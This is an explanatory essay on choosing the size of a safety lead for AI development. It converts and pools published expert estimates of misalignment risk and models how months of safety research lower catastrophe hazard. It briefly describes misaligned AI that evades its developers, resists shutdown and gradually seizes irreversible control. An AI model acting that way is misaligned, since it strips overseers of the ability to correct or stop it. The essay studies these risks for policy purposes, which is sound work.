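# How Large a Safety Lead Should Be When Estimates of AI Misalignment Risk Disagree

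## What a safety lead is and what must be decided

A safety lead is how many months a safety-minded AI project is ahead of its closest less careful rival. The project can use those months to make its systems safer before it builds stronger ones. Suppose a government, or a group of developers acting together, asks an adviser how many months of lead to secure and how many of them to use for safety work. The adviser consults people who have studied the danger for years. Some put the chance of disaster below 1 percent, and others think it close to certain. The adviser cannot wait for them to agree, because the rival keeps working.

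Governments and companies face this decision now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending an extra year or two on safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants developers to slow down but not to halt training. Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026) that US President Donald Trump opposes slowing down because it would risk the country's lead over China. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an example in which development at full speed (no pause and no added safety requirement) carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China lowers the chance to around 40 percent. The group gives these figures only as an illustration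 and says it is highly uncertain about how hard the safety problem is.

### Misalignment and catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern system rather than write its behaviour line by line. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares training to growing a plant, because people set the conditions for growth but cannot predict the exact structure that comes out. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but it is more serious in one that can evade its developers and resist shutdown.

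Catastrophe here means the irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI. The economist Li Gan (2026) uses essentially the same definition in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The definition excludes accidents from which people recover, however severe, and harm that people deliberately cause with AI that obeys them.

It is harder to say when control has been lost permanently. The AI Futures Project expects a takeover to involve many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. A late marker, such as more than a billion deaths, may come long after governments lose the ability to intervene. An earlier one, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data centre, would be more useful, but it is vaguer and harder to agree on. Two experts who both put the risk at 10 percent may therefore have different events in mind.

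### Why a lead matters

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) divides the organisations that might build very powerful AI into cautious and incautious ones, according to how seriously they take misalignment. He compares them to people crossing a minefield together, where a single mine could endanger everybody. A cautious developer that hurries may cause a disaster itself. If it moves too slowly, an incautious developer deploys first and causes the disaster instead.

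Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers will together stay strong enough to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by keeping those systems from causing the worst damage. Containment may well require powerful AI, so a cautious developer that quits loses the means to do it. Even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-wracking, because many developers could build such systems and any of them might skip the extra work.

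A lead gives the cautious developer time to check its systems while nobody else can yet deploy comparable ones. Karnofsky's longer *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes an imaginary company, Magma, in this position. Magma could build transformative AI within a year, and it has six months to two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying it. Magma has to weigh the danger from its own systems against the danger that others deploy powerful, misaligned ones, which Karnofsky calls "inaction risk". He warns that a developer in Magma's place will be inclined to think that acting first would leave the world better off.

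A lead matters less when rivals hold back, as they sometimes do, but a careful project needs one for the cases in which it cannot count on their restraint. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example with two countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The first country has reason to rush if it expects its competitor to rush, but it can easily have reason to hold back if it expects restraint, because rushing would add 40 points of extinction risk. Commercial firms may behave similarly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Faster safety progress,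 a higher hazard and greater patience all make the firms more likely to slow down without being told to.

### Spending a lead and holding it

A lead of some months can be spent by delaying capability to do safety work, which lets the rival catch up, or held as an advantage in capability or resources. People who call for "a bigger lead" can mean either, so an adviser has to say which.

People in this field have written about spending a lead since at least July 2017, the date of a list of *things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" for the case in which one developer is far enough ahead to slow down alone without falling behind, and points out that this works only until the lead runs out. A developer that keeps slowing after that drops out of the race, and those still in it pose the original danger. Amodei proposed in 2025 that democracies "spend"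 part of their lead on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and thought that even one or two years could decide whether the methods were ready in time. The time available depends heavily on politics. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) allows ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company can use only its own lead.

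The case for holding a lead is largely about power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would let democracies shape the rules for AI and negotiate from strength. It also argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Holding a lead may therefore also help safety by relieving that pressure. But a project that is 12 months ahead and spends nine of them has only three left to hold.

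Securing a lead also has downsides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and Carlsmith observes that if everyone races for a lead to use up later, nobody may end up with much of one.

### The four inputs

The right size for the lead depends on more than the estimated danger. Carlsmith, discussing an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains that even an initial risk of 99 percent need not justify a long delay. The decision depends roughly on how fast the risk falls during the delay, compared with what is lost by waiting. The adviser therefore needs four inputs. The last column of the table gives their values in an invented example.

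| Input | Meaning | Value in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-lead risk (p0) | The probability of catastrophe if no month goes to extra safety work | 0.5, 5, 25, 75 or 99 percent, depending on the expert |
| Return on lead (k) | The proportional rate at which a month of lead lowers the remaining risk | 0.05, or about 5 percent a month |
| Price of a month (c) | What a month of delay costs, stated in the catastrophe probability one would accept to avoid it | 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points |
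| Available lead | The longest delay possible before a rival catches up | 12 months |

In the illustration, a project that spends a lead of L months brings the risk down to p0·exp(−kL), where exp(x) stands for the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The delay costs cL. The total loss is the sum of the two:

loss = p0·exp(−kL) + cL

For the expert who puts the zero-lead risk at 25 percent, one month of lead lowers the risk to about 23.8 percent. Each further month removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, and therefore slightly fewer percentage points. The downside of each month stays the same, however, so the question is where to stop. Using all 12 months would leave about 55 percent of the initial risk, whichever of the five estimates is right.

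A decision-maker can express the harm of a month's delay as the largest increase in the probability of catastrophe they would accept to avoid it. If they set this at 0.1 percentage points, they would accept a rise from 5.0 to 5.1 percent to avoid one month of delay. This puts the harm of waiting and the danger of hurrying in the same unit, so the adviser can add them.

The illustration gives all five experts the same k and the same c, but real experts would probably disagree about these too. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent may also doubt that a few months of research would help. The return on lead is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

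### From hazard to probability

Some proposals and models state the danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The AI Futures Project, for instance, suggests a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. To compare such a figure with an expert's overall probability, one adds up the monthly hazards to get a cumulative hazard H and converts it:

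P = 1 − exp(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying chances of survival. The chance of surviving a very short stretch of time is one minus the hazard in that stretch. The chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these chances, which approaches exp(−H) as the stretches become shorter. P is the chance of not surviving the period, so it equals 1 − exp(−H).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in the last month matters only if the first eleven have passed safely.

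For small risks, the probability and the cumulative hazard are nearly equal, but for large risks the hazard is noticeably larger. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not to 37.5. So if safety work "cuts the risk" by some proportion, its effect depends on which of the two it cuts. The illustration applies its 5 percent monthly cut to the probability, so 12 months lower the most pessimistic expert's estimate from 99 percent to about 54. If the same proportional cut applied to the cumulative hazard, as the effect of safety knowledge does in Gan's model, the estimate would still be about 92 percent. At a zero-lead risk of 0.5 percent, the two methods give almost the same result.

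Gan also follows Bostrom in separating two sources of hazard. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from moving up to a more capable model, which may behave in ways that nobody has seen before, so its size depends on how big the increase in capability is. During a pause, step hazard stops, but state hazard keeps accumulating because the existing models are still running. Using a lead therefore has to include safety work as well as delay, because an idle pause adds months of exposure and no protection.

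### The order of work

The adviser faces deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model. The adviser can reasonably choose a lead in several ways. An adviser who uses expected value weights each estimate by its credibility and picks the lead with the lowest average loss. One who uses minimax regret considers how far each lead could fall short of the best choice for someone who knew the truth, and picks the lead whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. One who uses robust methods looks for a lead that does acceptably well under every assumption that nobody can rule out.

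The adviser first checks that the estimates of zero-lead risk refer to the same event over the same period, then estimates the return on lead, the harm from a month of delay, and how much delay the rival's position allows. Next, the adviser applies the three approaches to the same inputs, so that any difference in the results comes from the approaches themselves. Finally, the adviser varies the inputs to see which ones change the recommendation, and decides what new evidence would justify lengthening or shortening the lead.

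## Making the probability estimates comparable

Published estimates of the danger vary partly because forecasters were answering different questions. They have given figures for human extinction, loss of control and the death of a tenth of humanity. Their deadlines differ by decades, and they make different assumptions about how hard people will work on safety. An adviser who compares the raw numbers will mistake some of these differences for disagreement about AI.

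### What people have estimated

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

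The wording affected the answers. Some randomly chosen respondents answered a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was higher, at 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so consistent answers to this version would have been lower than answers to the broader question.

Critics have argued that the survey overstates the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and many suspect that worried researchers are more willing to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation does not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent. Worried specialists may still be overrepresented, but that does not explain the median.

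The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher. About a tenth of the invited researchers replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its invitation list.

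Professional forecasters tend to give lower figures. In May and June 2026, a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of prediction) estimated the probability that AI would directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar describes, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament treated extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity as separate events, as Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median superforecaster put the probability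 of extinction from AI well below 1 percent. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, instead estimated the probability of misaligned takeover, at 25 percent.

Several current and former AI company employees have also published figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger called this a personal view and considers current models low-risk. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares his estimate with two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date, and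 Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving spoke in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its speakers through its own contacts and does not consider them representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

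Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the top of the range. Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage, but the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
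|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 10% |
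| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takeover | By 2100 | 25% |
| Williams, 2026 | Human extinction | Within three years, with no regulation or slowdown | 70% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | Full-speed development over about 18 months | 75%, as an example |
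| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Human extinction | If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certainty |

### Restating an estimate

The adviser needs every figure to be a zero-lead risk, but few published figures are. The best remedy is to ask the experts who gave them for their zero-lead estimates. If that is impossible, the adviser can sometimes convert a figure by adjusting it in turn for the event, the time horizon and the assumed safety effort.

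Some estimates describe the event too vaguely to convert. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". It also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Either estimate could cover a war that people fight with obedient AI.

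Other estimates concern much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. They counted a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as a catastrophe. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without anyone losing control of AI, so an adviser should leave such a figure out.

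Estimates of extinction risk are easier to convert, because a misaligned AI that kills everyone has also taken control. The chance of takeover is therefore at least as high as the chance of extinction from misaligned AI, and it is higher if some takeovers leave people alive. Someone who gives 10 percent for extinction and thinks half of all takeovers would end in extinction is implicitly giving 20 percent for takeover.

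An estimate's deadline can easily change when the estimate is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article uses "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. A simple way to convert an estimate to a different deadline is to assume a constant hazard. A 10 percent chance over ten years then becomes about 5 percent over five years, and about 54 percent by 2100.

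The figure for 2100 is probably far too high, because the annual risk may not stay constant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, the median expert gave a probability of 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. A constant annual risk that produced 5 percent by 2050 would produce about 14 percent by 2100, so the experts seem to expect the annual risk to fall after mid-century.

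The relevant period for deciding on a lead starts when AI becomes capable of escaping control, whenever that happens. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate is of this kind, covering the time from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. An estimate with a calendar deadline is lowered by the chance that such AI does not arrive by then. Dividing the estimate by the probability of arrival before the deadline corrects for this, provided that most of the danger comes soon after arrival.

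Most people who estimate the risk are predicting what will happen. Their figures average over futures in which governments regulate or developers slow down, so they already reflect some extra safety work. Hubinger's estimate and the survey medians are of this kind, and the adviser has to raise them to get a zero-lead risk. Williams explicitly excluded regulation and slowdowns, and the AI Futures Project's figure assumes full speed, so both need little or no adjustment. The zero-lead risk still takes into account the safety work that developers would do anyway. In Gan's model, for example, a developer at full speed still gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, and the 75 percent estimate already reflects this.

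Estimates can change a great deal depending on how much effort to reduce the risk respondents assume. When the experts in the Delphi study assumed cost-effective mitigations, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added. Their median answer was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The added word may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about the danger, and they answered more than two years after the researchers.

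The table shows each step of the conversion for an invented expert who gives an 8 percent chance of extinction from misaligned AI within ten years. The last step uses the return on lead from the illustration, k = 0.05.

| Adjustment | What the expert also believes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Half of all takeovers would end in extinction | 8 ÷ 0.5 | 16% |
| Horizon | AI capable of takeover has an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years | 16 ÷ 0.8 | 20% |
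| Safety effort | Developers are as likely to spend 12 months on extra safety work as to spend none | 20 ÷ 0.774 | 26% |

About 55 percent of the zero-lead risk remains after twelve months of extra work, and all of it remains with no extra work. The average is 77.4 percent, so the adviser divides the expert's estimate by 0.774 to get the zero-lead risk. An estimate of 8 percent becomes about 10.3 percent, which is close to the middle estimate in the illustration, even though the expert's beliefs haven't changed.

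The last adjustment is sensitive to k. The result would be 22 percent with k at 0.02 and 31 percent with k at 0.10. For high estimates, the method can also produce probabilities above 100 percent. If someone gives 70 percent and is already counting on 12 months of extra work, the same division produces a zero-lead risk of 128 percent. Such a person must either expect safety work to help less than it does in the illustration or think that it reduces the cumulative hazard rather than the probability. Applying the reduction to the hazard gives a zero-lead risk of about 89 percent.

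### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

Restating the estimates narrows the range, but real disagreement remains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find its causes. The institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group initially put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

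Neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers found little sign that misunderstanding or lack of effort caused the disagreement, and differing expectations about the next few years explained little of it. Resolving even one of the best short-term questions would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans before 2100. They disagreed more about how quickly powerful AI would then change the world, how hard it would be to keep such systems under control, and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs.

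The two groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics, then, expected serious harm eventually, but not suddenly or soon. For an adviser, the two groups disagree about how much time there will be to respond, which directly affects the value of a lead.

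Optimists and pessimists on the institute's 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but only some expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. A forecaster with a low risk estimate may therefore be assuming a slowdown that the adviser has not yet recommended.

Individual forecasters are unsure of their own answers too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. An adviser who records only one number per expert misses the second half, so it is better to ask for a range as well.

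### Combining the estimates

Some decision methods need a single probability. Pooling combines several people's estimates into one, and the result depends on the pooling method. For the illustration's five estimates (0.5, 5, 25, 75 and 99 percent), the arithmetic mean is 41 percent, the median is 25 percent, and averaging the log odds gives 33 percent.

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 25 percent, for example, means odds of 1 to 3 and log odds of about −1.10. The adviser averages the five values and converts the result back:

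average log odds = (−5.29 − 2.94 − 1.10 + 1.10 + 4.60) / 5 = −0.73

This corresponds to odds of about 0.483 and a probability of 0.483/1.483, or 33 percent.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the adviser thinks that one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. If each has a one-in-five chance of being right, the overall probability of catastrophe equals the mean. In the illustration, the loss also rises linearly with the zero-lead risk, so the average loss across the experts equals the loss at the mean. The disadvantage is that high estimates dominate, because the two most pessimistic experts contribute 35 of the 41 points.

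Averaging log odds suits experts who each hold part of the evidence, because it gives weight to confident estimates near 0 or 100 percent. It also gives the same answer whether the adviser updates the pooled figure on new evidence or updates each expert's estimate and pools again. If a finding is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, both methods give 49 percent. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled figure gives 58 percent, while updating each expert's estimate first gives 47. These results agree only if the adviser also gives more weight to the experts who thought the finding more likely.

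Log odds, however, are very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the most optimistic expert said 0.005 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the pooled figure would fall from 33 to 16 percent, while the mean would barely change and the median would not change at all. An answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent would make the pooled figure 0 or 100 percent too, whatever everyone else said. This sensitivity matters because people are bad at expressing very small chances. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered with odds of one in some number.

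The median limits the effect of extreme or careless answers, which is a good reason to use it for large surveys. In a small group, it discards too much information. In the illustration, the expert who gave 75 percent could have given 26 and the median would still be 25.

The choice of experts can matter more than the formula. The illustration's estimates are meant to span the range of opinion, and two of the five are 75 percent or higher. Only about a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave 25 percent or more, which is why the survey's mean is less than half of the illustration's. An adviser can correct for this with weights. For instance, the AI Futures Project proposes that regulators take a weighted average of several independent assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. But no expert has a record of predicting AI catastrophes that could justify the weights,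 so the adviser should state the weights used and try others.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. These models learned from much of the same human writing, so treating them as 241 more experts would mostly count existing opinions again.

### Whether the numbers can guide a decision

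The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such figures at all. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a sound probability can come from past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path. Human extinction by AI has no past cases, and no accepted theory predicts it. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging this kind of event. Testing whether events rated at 1 percent happen one time in a hundred would take hundreds of comparable events, and a good record of forecasting elections or wars is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

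Some people who give estimates concede much of this. The International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade reasonable but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies to the general objection to such forecasts. She argues that every policy on a new technology relies on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. Without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. The survey answers also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace does not consider the forecasts highly reliable, and thinks they are a reason for more careful study more than for acting on the exact numbers.

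Another reply is that people can examine the reasons behind an estimate even when they cannot test the estimate itself. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. They used Yudkowsky and Soares's case as a difficult trial and concluded that the method could still be applied. An argument can rest on direct measurements of a system when uncertainty is low, but when uncertainty is very high it may have to rest on structural and theoretical claims, which reviewers can still challenge one by one. Such review can expose a weak argument, but it cannot show whether the right figure is 5 percent or 25 percent.

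The two sides are closer than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones, and do not recommend waiting for certainty. Their objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions that only a high estimate could justify, and a long delay may be one of them. But refusing to delay is also a bet that the zero-lead risk is low or that the extra months would achieve little.

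The objection does rule out false precision. A change of wording can double a survey's median, so an adviser has no good reason to treat 33 percent and 41 percent as different findings. The figures are also least trustworthy when money depends on them. The AI Futures Project, which wants legal limits based on assessors' estimates, expects AI companies to press the assessors for lower numbers. An adviser can reduce these problems by keeping the full range of restated estimates next to any pooled figure and recording the reasons for each estimate.

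## Estimating how much risk a month of lead removes

Nobody can count the catastrophes that a month of safety research prevents, so any figure for the return on lead (k) depends on judgement. An adviser can calculate k from one person's estimates of the risk with no extra time and the risk with a known amount of extra time, but few people have published both.

### A rate from two judgements

The AI Futures Project comes close to estimating how much risk a month of lead removes. In its illustrative example, regulation lowers the risk from 75 percent at full speed to around 40 percent. The 75 percent figure covers an 18-month takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The 40 percent figure depends on regulation that uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate) and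 keeps the United States ahead of China.

The example does not include the length of the delay. Gan assumes 12 months, because the group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The formula from the illustration then gives the return on lead:

0.75 × exp(−12k) = 0.40

k = ln(0.75 / 0.40) / 12 ≈ 0.052

Each month removes about 5.1 percent of the remaining probability, close to the illustration's 5 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed delay. If the regime used only nine months, k would be 0.070.

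The AI Futures Project also expects the regime to push companies towards safer but more expensive designs and closer monitoring, and to make them withdraw any model they catch misbehaving. A pause without these measures would probably reduce risk by less, so 0.052 may overstate the effect of delay alone.

### How knowledge lowers the hazard

Gan builds the same example into a model that separates what researchers learn from the danger of waiting. A developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, about how to align models, look inside them and test them. At any moment,

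hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × exp(−S)

State hazard comes from running the current model, and step hazard comes from training a stronger one. Knowledge (S) lowers both in the same proportion, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves them. In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so what researchers learn from today's model also lowers the hazard from later ones.

Slowing down can increase risk if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A slower developer takes the same steps and incurs the same step hazard, but spends longer with each dangerous model. A full pause is a little different because the developer's computing power keeps growing while it waits. It can then pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster, so people are exposed to them for less time. Gan warns that this advantage could shrink or reverse if very rapid progress is disproportionately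 dangerous.

To quantify the effect of learning, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. The calculation assumes that safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power and that computing power stops growing. The developer then follows the same full-speed path a year later, with an extra year's knowledge.

A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. The rate of learning has to be high enough to get from one to the other, even after counting the hazard during the pause. The solution is 0.0861 units of knowledge a month:

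- Twelve months of learning multiply all later hazard by exp(−12 × 0.0861) = 0.356, which leaves 0.493.
- The pause itself adds 0.018, because the first model of the takeoff period is already running.
- The total is 0.511, or a 40 percent risk.

A month of safety research therefore removes 1 − exp(−0.0861), or about 8.3 percent, of all later hazard. This adds to the reduction from the developer's usual safety research at full speed. Without that research, the hazard at the end of the takeoff period would be more than four times as high.

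### Why the two rates differ

The simple formula gives a reduction of 5.1 percent a month and the hazard model gives 8.3 percent, although both describe a fall in the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. They differ mainly because the formula applies the reduction to the probability itself, whereas the model applies it to the cumulative hazard. When the hazard is very high, removing some of it changes the probability little, because a developer that avoids one disaster will probably meet another. In the model, the first month of the pause therefore lowers the probability by about 4 percent of its value and the twelfth by about 6 percent.

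The hazard of waiting explains the rest of the difference. The 5.1 percent is net of the danger that accumulates during the pause, while the 8.3 percent includes only the benefit of learning.

The two approaches give the same result when the zero-lead risk is 75 percent, because both use the same example, but they give different results for other zero-lead risks. The table applies both to the illustration's five estimates, scaling the hazard of waiting in proportion to each expert's cumulative hazard. The last column gives the value of k that would produce the same 12-month result in the simple formula.

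| Zero-lead risk | After 12 months, simple formula | After 12 months, hazard model | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.27% | 0.18% | 0.083 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.082 |
| 25% | 13% | 10% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 40% | 40% | 0.052 |
| 99% | 53% | 82% | 0.016 |

A year of research reduces the most pessimistic expert's risk estimate much less in the hazard model than in the simple formula, but it reduces the three lowest estimates somewhat more. No data show whether safety research reduces the probability or the hazard by a steady proportion, so an adviser should be aware that using one k for everybody favours long delays at the top of the range.

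### The value of one more month

An average over a year does not tell the adviser what the next month is worth. Gan derives this by adding a short pause to the developer's path and leaving the rest of the path unchanged. Three quantities matter:

- A is the cumulative hazard still ahead.
- m is the knowledge that a month of research adds.
- w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model.

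A month of research multiplies all later hazard by exp(−m). When m is small, this removes a fraction of about m, so the saving is mA. The current model meanwhile adds w. The net saving is

value of a month = mA − w

At the start of the takeoff period, a month of lead removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard (0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235). Multiplying this by the 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at full speed gives a fall of about 2.9 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe. The simple formula gives 3.8 points for the first month.

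Later months of the same pause remove less risk, because the earlier ones have already removed part of the hazard. Twelve months remove as much risk as about 7.5 months would at the initial rate.

The value of a month also depends on when the pause starts. Capability rises slowly for most of the takeoff period and then very fast, so three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. By month 15.1, when those three months begin, A has fallen by only a quarter, but the model has become far more dangerous to keep running, and w has risen more than twentyfold. The value of a month is then 0.0895 − 0.0533, or about 0.036. It becomes negative at month 15.9, when another month of waiting adds more danger than the research removes.

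### What the developer does with the time

These figures assume that safety research keeps its usual share of computing power during the pause. If the developer also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, the safety share rises from 5 to 55 percent and learning becomes 2.16 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the 11-fold increase in the safety share because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning, such as studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns to computing power. If the developer instead gives all its computing power to customers, learning continues at half the usual speed.

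| Use of computing power in a 12-month pause at the start | Later hazard removed per month | Risk afterwards | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 4.2% | 57% | 0.023 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 8.3% | 40% | 0.052 |
| Capability research's share goes to safety | 17% | 15% | 0.135 |

The risk removed by a month of lead varies sixfold in this table, even though the pause and the underlying science are the same. An adviser who asks an expert how much a year of lead would reduce risk should therefore specify how much of the developer's staff and computing power would work on safety. Otherwise, one expert may assume no safety work during that year while another assumes an intensive effort.

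The top estimate also depends on having good research ideas and people who can use the extra computing power. Gan's figures for diminishing returns are illustrative, and returns might diminish sooner in a field short of experienced researchers.

### Early or late

In the basic model, the best time to pause is at the start, because knowledge gained early makes every later step safer and the existing AI is not yet very dangerous. A pause at the start that moves research computing power to safety cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause cuts it further.

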